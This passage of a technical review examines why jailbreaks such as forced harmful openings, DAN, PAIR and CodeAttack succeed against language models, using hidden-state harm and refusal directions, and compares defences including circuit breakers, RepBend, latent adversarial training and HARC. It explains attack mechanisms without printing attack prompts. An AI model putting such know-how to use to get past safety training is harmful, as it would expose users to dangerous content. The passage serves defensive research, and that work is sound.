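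A forced opening could work by suppressing the model's safety training, or the model could just be continuing the text in front of it. To distinguish these possibilities, Kwon repeated the attention experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training. Stopping the early answer from attending to the forced words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. As a control, removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control.

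The base model has no refusal training, so the forced opening has no refusal to suppress. The model's dependence on those words must come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text the way it began, which the chat model presumably inherits. When the opening's influence is cut, safety training makes the chat model shift more probability to refusing words than the base model does, so it sometimes refuses, while the base model's answer only becomes less harmful.

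This account fits the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that a short refusal at the start of an answer can make even a model without safety training look safe. The first few words strongly influence whether the rest of the answer is safe or harmful. The account also means that a prompt can produce a strong harmfulness signal and still get a harmful answer, without any hidden mechanism for overriding safety.

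The evidence comes from one independent researcher, and most of the causal experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, cutting attention to the forced words did not clearly restore refusals, though it still reduced harmful content. Kwon counted refusals by matching stock phrases. However, 45 of 48 non-refusals checked by hand on the smallest model contained harmful content, so vague answers do not explain the attack's success.

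### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Role-play and forced openings need different explanations, and averaging over many prompts could hide further differences within each type of attack. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore look for a separate explanation for each successful jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, compares a jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused and searches for the fewest changes to the model's hidden states on the jailbreak that make it refuse again.

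The changes are along features from a sparse autoencoder, so a person can try to interpret each one. Since the two prompts usually differ in length, LOCA stretches or shrinks the plain request's list of tokens to match the jailbreak's, and pairs the template tokens one to one. It then measures how far the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer to the jailbreak, $p_j$, are from those for the refused request, $p_o$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical.

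For every token $i$ and feature direction $v$ at a chosen layer, LOCA estimates how much a change would reduce that divergence:

$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\Vert\, p_j) \cdot v\Big]\,\Big[(h_{o,i} - h_{j,i}) \cdot v\Big]$$

Here $h_{j,i}$ is the jailbreak's hidden state and $h_{o,i}$ is the matching one from the refused request. The first bracket estimates how quickly the divergence changes as the hidden state moves along the feature, and the second gives the distance it would move. LOCA picks the token and feature with the most negative product and makes the change:

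$$h'_{j,i} = h_{j,i} - (h_{j,i} \cdot v)\,v + (h_{o,i} \cdot v)\,v$$

This sets that one feature of the jailbreak token's hidden state to its value in the refused request and leaves the rest unchanged. LOCA then recalculates all the estimates, because the first change may affect which change is best next, and repeats the process.

On Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the first word of the refusal took about 6 changes on average. It took about 9 on Gemma-3-27B, 10 on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-2B at the layers where the method worked well. Two earlier methods, which chose all their changes at once and averaged the gradient over tokens, usually failed even after 20 changes.

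The most useful tokens to edit depended on the layer. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request. By layer 15, it mostly changed template tokens, along with some punctuation in the request. This agrees with the role-play results, where edits to the template tokens worked well from about the tenth layer. It also supports the idea that the model processes the request in its early layers and, by the middle layers, uses the tokens at the end of the prompt to gather the information that leads to refusal.

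Kumar and Ahuja closely examined one explanation for a jailbreak that gave Llama a persona with special privileges. At layer 11, they restored the refusal with two changes, strengthening a feature at the start of the answer that is normally active after harmful requests and weakening a feature associated with requests for computer code. This suggests that the persona weakened a response to harm and made the prompt resemble an ordinary programming task. At layer 3, however, restoring the refusal took five changes, and the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

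A small set of changes may restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak altered to succeed. In this example, the prompt had more than 600 tokens and the autoencoder more than 125,000 features, so LOCA could choose from tens of millions of possible changes. Some of them may trigger a refusal in a way that has little to do with the attack. Matching the request tokens at random also worked about as well as matching them in order, which makes it harder to treat the particular tokens as an explanation.

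Relying on the first word is also a problem because some jailbreaks get the model to begin with a refusal and then comply, so its first word already matches the first word of its answer to the refused request. This was true of 10.0% of the successful jailbreaks on Llama and 5.5% on Gemma-2. To check whole answers, Kumar and Ahuja used an automatic judge on 50 Llama jailbreaks after 20 changes each, and LOCA still prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods did.

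Despite these limits, the per-prompt results make it risky to infer the cause of an individual jailbreak from an average. Most role-play prompts may weaken the refusal signal, but a particular one may succeed because of another feature, such as its resemblance to a coding request. Even in the role-play study, the same kind of edit on the same model restored nearly every refusal under one text and almost none under another. A defence that strengthens one direction could therefore stop many of these attacks and still fail on prompts that succeed for a different reason.

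## Does a model register harm while it is writing the answer?

A prompt can disguise a harmful request, but a useful answer usually has to spell out the harmful content. The model processes each token it writes as part of the text so far, so a model that represented the prompt as harmless might represent the conversation as harmful once it has written part of the answer. A defence against jailbreaks that hide harm could then act on that representation. Several teams have found signs of harm in hidden states during the answer, but they disagree about whether the signs grow or fade as the answer gets longer.

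### Directions computed from answers

Chua and colleagues built a second pair of directions from the model's answers. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 answer tokens for three kinds of text: harmful answers, refusals, and answers to ordinary requests. Because the model refuses plain harmful requests, they ablated the refusal direction to obtain the harmful answers. The directions are

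$$v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{normalize}(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}) \qquad v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{refuse}} = \mathrm{normalize}(\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}})$$

Chua and colleagues report that harm and refusal are nearly orthogonal in late layers, but this describes Llama-3.1-8B better than Qwen-2.5-7B. On Llama, the cosine between the answer-side harm and refusal directions falls from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27, an angle of about 74 degrees. On Qwen, it rises from 0.42 to 0.69, an angle of about 46 degrees. Chua and colleagues still list the answer-side separation as a property shared by all five model families they compare.

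These cosines are also hard to interpret because the harmful average appears in both formulas, with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far from one another, the cosine would be −0.5 instead of 0. A positive cosine means that going from a benign answer to a harmful one covers some of the distance towards a refusal. On Qwen, the three averages are closer to lying on a line, with harmful answers in the middle.

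### Persona and rewriting attacks look harmful again

At layer 27 of Llama, answers obtained with DAN or PAIR grouped with ordinary harmful answers and had high readings on both directions. This is a large change for PAIR, whose prompts had a negative harmfulness signal. The grouping was the same in Qwen. In both models, CodeAttack answers were separate from benign answers, but they had weaker readings and did not group with the harmful ones.

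Chua and colleagues contradict themselves on CodeAttack, because later in the paper they describe its answers as clustered with benign ones on both models. Their readings across layers support the earlier description, since they show a moderate but visible harm signal on Llama between layers 8 and 28.

They measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, so the result shows only that the signal becomes strong at some point in the answer. The harmful and benign answers also came from different sets of prompts (AdvBench and UltraChat), so the harm direction may partly reflect differences in subject matter.

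The high refusal readings for DAN and PAIR seem odd, because these answers comply. The positive cosine between the harm and refusal directions could explain the readings, since it means a harmful answer will tend to score higher than a benign one on the refusal direction even if the model has no tendency to stop.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) separates harm from refusal more directly, but in a diffusion language model. This kind of model starts with blank answer positions and fills them in over several steps, so researchers can read the hidden states at those positions before any answer text exists. A classifier trained on these states gave a median harm score of 0.9984 to harmful requests that the model went on to comply with and 0.0079 to benign requests that it refused. Harmful requests that the model refused also scored highly. The classifier therefore tracks harm more than refusal, although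 a tenth of the refused benign requests scored above 0.917. Since the positions were still blank, the signal must have come from the prompt, so the result can't show that a model recognises harm in text it has already written.

### Harmful and benign answers become harder to tell apart

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude in *Bleeding Pathways* that a model gets worse at distinguishing harmful from safe output as it writes, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. An earlier version of the paper, *Align in Depth* (2025), gives the experiments in detail.

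They first examined the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They rewrote AdvBench requests into harmless ones that kept most of the wording, then put both versions through the same two attacks. One attack disguised the request and had the model reconstruct it, and the other presented it as code to complete. On Llama-3-8B, linear probes were nearly perfect on the plain requests but only about 80% accurate on the disguised ones. The main directions of variation hardly separated the disguised harmful prompts from the disguised harmless ones. A disguised harmful prompt can therefore look benign along those directions even though the hidden state still contains some information that distinguishes it. That information may only be the words that differ between the two versions.

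To study the answers, Zhang, Liu and colleagues added an optimised attack called FLRT and trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. The benign examples were answers to the harmless requests under the same attack, excluding any that a safety classifier flagged as harmful. In the original models, the probes became less accurate once the answers reached their harmful content.

When that happened depended on the attack. In their examples, the practical content began after about 16 tokens with FLRT, 44 with the reconstruction attack and 187 with the code attack. An average over the first 32 tokens would have ended long before the harmful part of the code attack's answer. This may explain why CodeAttack answers had such weak readings in *HARC*. The model may have seemed to miss the harm partly because the readings were taken before the answers contained much of it.

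The early drop in probe accuracy doesn't have to mean that the model has lost track of the harm. In all three examples, the answer restates the task before carrying it out, so probes could do well on the restatement just by detecting the words of the request. Later, the answers differ more in what they contain at a given position, which makes harm harder to detect for a probe trained only on that position.

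### Two measurements that can both be right

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome.

| | *HARC* | *Align in Depth* |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Direction averaged over 32 tokens, attacks read at their peak | Every token separately |
| Layers | All, with most detail at layer 27 | All |
| Attacks | Persona, rewriting, code | Optimised, reconstruction, code |
| Benign comparison | Ordinary requests without an attack | Harmless requests under the same attack |
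| Quantity | Strength along a fixed direction | Accuracy of newly trained probes |

The benign comparison probably matters most. Suppose scores in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the groups are the same size, and their averages are $d$ apart. The best possible threshold then classifies a share

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

of the answers correctly, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Take harmful answers with an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If ordinary benign answers average 0.1, the accuracy is 99.4%. If benign answers written under the same attack average 0.4, it is only 84.1%, although the harmful answers have exactly the same scores as before. More variation within each group would lower the accuracy too.

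A strong harm signal early in the answer is therefore compatible with declining separability later, but the papers' interpretations conflict. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is generating, while Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it increasingly fails to. Neither experiment fully supports its conclusion, because Chua and colleagues did not follow the signal through long answers, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked only at the token the model had just reached.

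### The same answer read at a different token

That last choice matters. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) interrupted answers at various points, inserted the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, and compared the hidden state at an inserted token with the one at the last answer token.

At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and benign conversations overlapped at both tokens before the answer began. As the answer got longer, they overlapped more at the last answer token, which agrees with *Bleeding Pathways*, but became easier to separate at the inserted token. Linear probes on the inserted token were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families and outperformed probes on the last answer token at every layer.

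This largely reconciles the results. The information about harm stays available in the conversation, but the model mostly uses the hidden state at an ordinary answer token to continue the sentence. At a template token, the model can attend to the whole answer at the point where it would normally begin a reply and decide whether to refuse.

Template tokens also carry the refusal signal, so the probes could be detecting a tendency to refuse. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, often failed to refuse after the inserted tokens, and a probe on the same tokens still identified nearly all the harmful answers. This suggests that the probes detect more than a tendency to refuse. The harm signal also appeared in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. However, the harmful answers in these tests came from another model, which the researchers had trained to misbehave. The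 tests therefore don't show when harm would become detectable in reasoning that a model writes itself.

### Why recognition doesn't stop the answer

Chua and colleagues suggest that the answer-side signal comes too late to change the model's course, which is already set. They didn't test this causally, but other experiments are consistent with it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave models harmful answers one token at a time and measured how unlikely each token was under the model. In Llama-3-8B the first token was very unlikely, but once it was in place, the tokens after it were much less so. From the second token to the eighth, the harmful text was about as likely under the chat model as under the base model, and sometimes likelier, so safety training had mainly made the first token less likely.

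They attribute this to a shortage of training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns safe. Without them, little in training teaches a model to refuse when its own answer shows signs of harm. This explanation agrees with Kwon's finding that forced openings work mainly through ordinary text continuation.

The inserted template tokens provide a test because they leave the harmful text unchanged and give the model a new place to begin. When Claude Sonnet 4 was forced to begin its answer with 100 harmful tokens, it refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests. After Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the template tokens, it refused more than 95%, even when the harmful opening was 500 tokens long. Asking the model whether its answer is harmful can have a similar effect. After a 500-token harmful opening, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on four sets of requests,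 but it refused 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to judge its answer.

So these models can identify the harm, but they continue because nothing at an ordinary answer token prompts them to use that information. The inserted tokens both gather the evidence at one token and provide a fresh start, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the recovery.

A refusal-like hidden state may not be enough to stop an answer either. Park and Kim (2026) found that how closely a model's hidden states align with refusal directions does not predict how well it withstands harmful text injected partway through an answer. Using a harm signal that appears while the model is writing therefore requires connecting it to the model's behaviour.

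### Acting on the signal partway through

DeepAlign, the method in *Bleeding Pathways*, makes that connection through training. It shows the model a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, then switches to a safe answer on a related topic. The loss moves hidden states near the switch towards those of a safe conversation and away from those of the harmful one. In the trained models, probes separated harmful from benign answers better after the harmful content began, and the models assigned the harmful text a much lower probability.

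When Zhang, Liu and colleagues removed the part of the loss that acts on the last tokens of the harmful opening, the probes became less accurate and the code attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 0% to 86%. This is some evidence that separability matters for safety, though removing part of a loss can also change a model in other ways. The probe comparison is also limited because the trained models rarely produced harmful answers, so the researchers had to use answers written by the original models.

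Steering during generation may work without retraining. In an experiment in Xu's thesis, it blocked 11 of 14 harmful answers and preserved all 50 benign ones. The result is only suggestive with so few examples. The hidden states in the experiment also distinguished refusal from harmful compliance, rather than harmful text from harmless text.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and insert tokens into the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, to check it. They stop the answer if a probe on the inserted tokens detects harm or if the model starts to refuse. The probe cut the average success rate of several prompt attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, from above 50% to below 3%, with few refusals of benign requests. The main advantage of these checks over a detector that reads only the request is that they can work even when the prompt looks harmless.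 But a check in the first few dozen tokens would miss the harm in an answer that turns harmful only after token 187, and widely spaced checks may let some harmful text reach the user before the model stops.

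## Which internal signal does each activation-level training method act on?

Unlike checks run while the model answers, activation-level training changes the model itself, so that harmful text triggers a reaction in its hidden states without an outside monitor. Circuit breakers, RepBend and HARC do this with a loss computed on hidden states. Latent adversarial training and refusal feature adversarial training disturb the hidden states but compute the loss on the model's output text, so they fit the definition only loosely.

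In all five methods, researchers label the training examples as harmful or harmless, and the loss sets how the model should treat each kind. To reduce the loss, the model has to rely on some feature that separates the two, so the training helps against a jailbreak only if that feature is still present under the attack. The choice of tokens and training examples therefore matters as much as the loss formula.

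### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its hidden states with those of the model they are training. Their method has one term for harmful text $x_s$ and another for text $x_r$ that the model should treat as before:

$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big) \qquad L_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \rVert_2$$

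The rerouting term $L_s$ penalises the model while its hidden states on harmful text still point roughly the way they used to. It reaches zero when the new states are perpendicular to the old ones, so the model gains nothing by moving them further. The retention term $L_r$ penalises any change on the other text. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_r$$

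Training starts with almost all the weight on the rerouting term and ends with the two terms weighted equally. For Llama-3-8B, with $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps, the rerouting weight falls from about 10 to 5 while the retention weight rises from about 0 to 5. The rerouting term applies at layers 10 and 20. Zou and colleagues use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Training takes 20 minutes on one GPU.

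This loss compares whole hidden states and does not use the harmfulness or refusal direction. Two states can be perpendicular overall and still have the same component along a particular direction, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do along the first axis. A model with circuit breakers could therefore keep its full harmfulness signal, and it need not gain a refusal signal. Zou and colleagues expect the rerouted states to lead to incoherent output or refusals, and they leave rerouting toward a refusal direction to future work.

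The rerouting term applies to both the user's text and the assistant's. The harmful examples are short requests with harmful answers, written by a model without safety training. Llama-3 normally refuses such requests, so its hidden states while reading one may reflect an upcoming refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the request from harmful examples and keep only the answer, so that the model has to react to the harmful answer text itself. An attack that hides the harm in the request could still trigger the circuit breaker once the answer makes the harm explicit.

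The loss may act mainly on answers. For Llama-3, the retention data includes ordinary conversations, XSTest prompts and refusals of harmful requests. Hidden states at the request are the same whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows, so if the retention term also covers the request, it holds those states in place while the rerouting term pushes them away. The two terms don't conflict in the answer, because the refusal and the harmful answer are different text.

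Measurements confirm that the trained model reacts to answer text. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after training changed sharply within that opening, from layer 10 upwards. On one of their Mistral-7B prompts, the change came only after the model had begun to write. They also trained probes on answer tokens from the same data, and stopping the model whenever a probe detected harm prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The answers therefore contain a usable signal, at least for the attacks they tested.

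The method's main assumption is that the hidden states behind a harmful output don't depend on how the attacker obtained it. If so, developers need examples of harmful outputs but not of every attack. The assumption is plausible when the answer is ordinary prose, but less so for CodeAttack, because Chua and colleagues found that its answers don't group with other harmful answers. The type of harm also matters, because when Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection carried over best to categories close to the training data.

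The researchers, several of whom worked at Gray Swan AI, built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. They present Cygnet as an experimental result, so it isn't evidence that the company uses this loss in a product.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, also compare the model with a frozen copy, but they measure distance instead of angle. If $d(x) = h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)$ is the change in the hidden states on text $x$, the loss is

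$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d(x_{\text{safe}})\rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert d(x_{\text{unsafe}})\rVert_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{sim}(A) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The safe text consists of harmless conversations and of harmful requests followed by refusals. The unsafe text consists of harmful requests followed by harmful answers. The first term keeps hidden states on safe text near the originals, and the second moves those on unsafe text away. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the model's word probabilities on safe text close to what they were.

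The third term is the average cosine similarity between the new hidden states on harmful requests, whether a refusal or a harmful answer follows. Yousefpour and colleagues describe it as drawing the model towards one refusal-like direction. The term itself rewards any shared direction, but the first term holds the refusal examples in place, so pulling all the states together should draw the harmful-answer states towards the refusal states.

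Circuit breakers measure the angle between a hidden state and the original, while RepBend measures the distance. Tripling a hidden state leaves its angle to the original at zero, so circuit breakers would count it as no change, whereas RepBend would count it as a large one. Circuit breakers also stop pushing when the states become perpendicular, but under RepBend's second term, moving further away always lowers the loss. RepBend's result therefore depends on when training stops and how strongly the other terms counteract this one. The method trains for 300 steps on Mistral 7B and 450 on Llama 3 8B, and Yousefpour and colleagues report that it is sometimes sensitive to the loss weights.

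Chua and colleagues retrained RepBend as a baseline for HARC. They say their version follows the published algorithm exactly, but the formula they give squares both distances. Squaring makes the push stronger the further the states have already moved, so their RepBend results may reflect a harsher method than the original.

RepBend preserves the hidden states of safe text at every layer but pushes those of unsafe text away from their original values only from layer 20 upwards, where Yousefpour and colleagues found the largest gains. The algorithm doesn't specify which token positions the loss covers. Part of the data pairs the same harmful request with both a refusal and a harmful answer. If the loss covers the request, the request's hidden states enter the safe-text term with weight 0.5 and the unsafe-text term with weight −0.5, so on these pairs the two terms largely cancel in the late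 layers. As with circuit breakers, the loss can act freely only on the answer.

Training did change how the model processes prompts, so the cancellation can't be complete. Yousefpour and colleagues compared 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised requests, and found the two groups further apart after training, especially in late layers. WildJailbreak also supplied a third of the training examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the separation holds for unfamiliar disguises.

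RepBend's harmful training examples include disguised requests, whereas those used for circuit breakers are mostly direct. RepBend therefore doesn't depend on a disguised prompt already having a high harmfulness signal. It can learn other features of the disguises in its data, although a new kind of attack may have none of them.

### Latent adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it and teach it to refuse the attacks, but searching for attack text is slow. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for a disturbance of the model's hidden states, which developers can adjust directly.

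Let $f$ be the part of the model before the disturbance and $g$ the part after it. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The method alternates between an attacker, which adjusts the disturbance $\delta$, and a defender, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\text{attacker: } \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } \min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

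The attacker looks for the disturbance that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the defender trains the model to refuse despite it. The bound $\epsilon$ is needed because an unlimited disturbance could turn any request into any other. Sheshadri and colleagues disturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each with its own bound. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is computed from output tokens.

The method disturbs activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the defender use different answers. One language model wrote the requests, guided by examples from AdvBench, and two others wrote the harmful answers and refusals. To limit side effects, training either alternated with ordinary conversations or penalised changes in the model's word probabilities on them. The strongest version also disturbs the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It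 took about nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, compared with more than 6,000 times for R2D2, which searches for adversarial suffixes during training.

This method isn't aimed at a particular signal. The attacker can lower the harmfulness signal, lower the refusal signal or strengthen whatever favours answering, and gradient descent will find the combination that needs the smallest change. If that is lowering the refusal signal, the model will be trained mostly against that. The assumption is that a real jailbreak changes the prompt's hidden states in a way that resembles some disturbance within the bound.

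That seems reasonable for a suffix or persona added to a plainly worded request, but less so for obfuscation. Training always starts from a readable harmful request, and a small disturbance leaves most of what the model has computed about it in place. When a request is written as code, the model may never have computed much of that content. The search could learn to remove the harmfulness signal from a plain request, but the result would still only partly imitate a disguised one.

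Forced answer openings also fall outside the simulation, because the disturbance isn't applied to answer tokens. The training may still help against them, since the loss also pushes the model away from the harmful answers, which should make a harmful continuation less likely even after a harmful opening. This effect comes from the output loss rather than from a signal in the hidden states.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

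Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, replace the search with a single fixed operation. They compute the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, call it the refusal feature, and remove it from the hidden states of harmful requests while they train the model to refuse them. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to unit length, the operation is

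$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r + \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average part of harmless prompts' hidden states that lies along $\hat r$. This is the ablation introduced earlier, except that it sets the signal to its usual value for harmless prompts instead of zero. In early experiments, Yu and colleagues found that setting it to zero damaged the model's performance. They recompute the direction as training goes on, from randomly sampled prompts, because the direction moves as the weights change.

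They justify the operation by arguing that it imitates attacks. They took successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of handwritten templates, and measured how each attack shifted the average hidden state. On all three models, the shift pointed away from the refusal feature far more than chance would predict. Resetting the feature to its average value for the original requests stopped most of the attacks. They conclude that attacks share one mechanism, removing this feature.

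The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker than it looks. Two vectors can have a cosine similarity well above chance even when the larger part of each is perpendicular to the other, as with the jailbreak vectors of Ball and colleagues. Resetting the feature also steers the model towards refusal, which can make it refuse even harmless requests. So if a model starts refusing again after the reset, that doesn't show that the jailbreak worked by removing the feature. A better test would be to apply the same reset to harmless prompts inside the same jailbreaks and count how many the model still answers.

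Separate harmfulness and refusal signals change the meaning of this training. If $\hat v$ is the harmfulness direction, and the average for harmless prompts is close to zero, the harmfulness projection after the operation is

$$h' \cdot \hat v = h \cdot \hat v - (h \cdot \hat r)(\hat r \cdot \hat v)$$

Suppose a harmful request scores 0.8 along the harmfulness direction and 0.7 along the refusal direction. If the cosine between the directions is 0.1, removing the component along the refusal direction leaves a harmfulness score of 0.73. The training example is then almost exactly a refusal-only jailbreak, and the model can learn to refuse from the remaining harmfulness signal. If the cosine is 0.9, the harmfulness score drops to 0.17, and the model has to learn to use some other sign of harm. Because the cosine varies with depth, the same operation could simulate different attacks at different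 layers.

The token from which the direction is taken also matters. Yu and colleagues use the last token of the user's turn and treat the resulting direction as both the control for refusal and a predictor of harm. If that token belongs to the template, the direction is a refusal direction in the sense used here. If it is the last token of the request itself, calling it a refusal direction is misleading, because the same calculation at that position gives what Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness direction.

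The second reading would help explain conflicting findings about PAIR. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR prompts lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active on Llama-3.1-8B, while Yu and colleagues report that PAIR moves prompts away from the refusal feature. Both could be right if Yu's refusal feature is the same direction as Chua's harmfulness signal. This is a conjecture, since the models and prompts also differ.

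Even if the operation removes a harmfulness direction, it is a mild version of a harm-hiding jailbreak, because it deletes only one direction from the hidden states of a plainly worded request and leaves the rest of what the model computed from its wording. The training should therefore help most against suffixes, templates and personas, which leave the request readable. The operation takes little compute, since one subtraction replaces the thousands of model evaluations that a search for a single attack can require.

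The general objective that Yu and colleagues give is the same contest as in latent adversarial training, with a safety score that the attacker lowers and the defender raises. Their text describes this score as a log-likelihood ratio, which would be

$$z = \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal})}{p_\theta(\text{compliance})}$$

The paper's printed equation divides one log probability by the other. Because both are negative, that ratio gets smaller as refusal becomes more likely, so the intended quantity is presumably the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The paper reports that removing the refusal feature comes close to the worst disturbance an attacker could find. If that is right, much of latent adversarial training probably acts on that feature too.

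### HARC

HARC is the only one of these methods that trains a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal by name. Chua and colleagues measure the first at the last instruction token and the second at the last template token:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{inst}}, v_{\text{harm}}) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{post}}, v_{\text{ref}})$$

The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

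$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

These are hinge losses, which fall to zero once a score reaches the required value. If the margin $m$ is 0.5, a harmful prompt with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only its refusal signal. A harmless prompt has no loss when both scores are at or below zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same formulas to the answer, using the average hidden state over its first 32 tokens and the two directions they computed from answers.

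Two further loss terms act on the model's output. The first trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and the second keeps its word probabilities on harmless conversations close to the original model's. The second term has ten times the weight of each of the others because Chua and colleagues consider general ability the easiest thing to damage. The harmful prompts come from the data Zou and colleagues released for circuit breakers.

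To choose layers, they score each one by how well the four directions fit the intended pattern:

$$\text{score} = \big(1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|\big)\big(1 - |\cos(v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{harm}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{ref}})|\big)\,|\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{harm}})|\;|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, v^{\text{ans}}_{\text{ref}})|$$

A layer scores well if harm and refusal are separate at both positions and each direction on the prompt resembles its counterpart in the answer. The score is a product, so one low factor makes it low. The rule ranks layers but sets no minimum score. At layer 27 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the last three factors are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.30, so the score can't exceed 0.03. Chua and colleagues trained layers 21 to 24 on that model and describe them as similar. On Llama-3.1-8B they trained layers 25 to 28.

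Training lasts 4,000 steps, starting with the two best layers and rising to four over the first 1,000. The directions stay fixed within each step. Every 200 steps, Chua and colleagues compute new ones from the current model and blend them with the old:

$$v \leftarrow \mathrm{normalize}(0.7\,v_{\text{old}} + 0.3\,v_{\text{fresh}})$$

After ten such updates, the original direction has a weight of only about 3%, so halfway through training the loss is based almost entirely on directions from the changed model.

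### How HARC ties refusal to harm

HARC's loss has no term that makes one signal depend on the other, although Chua and colleagues describe the method as coupling the two. The loss adds two separate penalties, and the researchers' labels determine when they apply. A model could satisfy both by reacting to the same wording in two places, without its refusals depending on its harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling is indirect and builds up over many steps as they recompute the directions.

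The trained models show signs of this coupling. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose clearly in the trained layers and stayed higher in the layers after them. That makes it harder for an attack to lower the refusal signal alone, but an attack that lowers the harmfulness signal may now lower the refusal signal too. Coupling is therefore most useful when some sign of harm remains to trigger both signals.

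Chua and colleagues added the answer-side loss with this problem in mind, but it isn't clear that the loss trains on harmful answers. The training data they describe pair each harmful request with a refusal. If they compute the answer-side loss on those examples, it shapes the hidden states of refusals, and any effect on harmful answers has to come from generalisation. Circuit breakers and RepBend train directly on harmful answers.

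After training, CodeAttack prompts still grouped with benign ones. Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the gradient, the slope that training follows, grows with a state's existing signal, so a state with no harmfulness signal gives the loss nothing to work on. Their own formula implies the opposite. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \cos(h, v) = \frac{\hat v - \cos(h, v)\,\hat h}{\lVert h \rVert} \qquad\text{with length}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

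For a hidden state of a given length, the push towards the harmfulness direction is largest when the cosine is zero, so a CodeAttack prompt labelled as harmful would produce a strong push. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no such prompts, so the model learned a feature from plain requests that was missing or weak in the disguised ones.

This suggests that the limit is partly a gap in the training data. Developers could add obfuscated requests to the training set, as RepBend does with its disguised prompts. They would also need harmless requests in the same code format, or the model could lower the loss by treating all such code as harmful. The model could then learn to recognise the harm only if its hidden states distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in that format. The probes in *Align in Depth* suggest that they do, though to a lesser extent than for plain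 requests.

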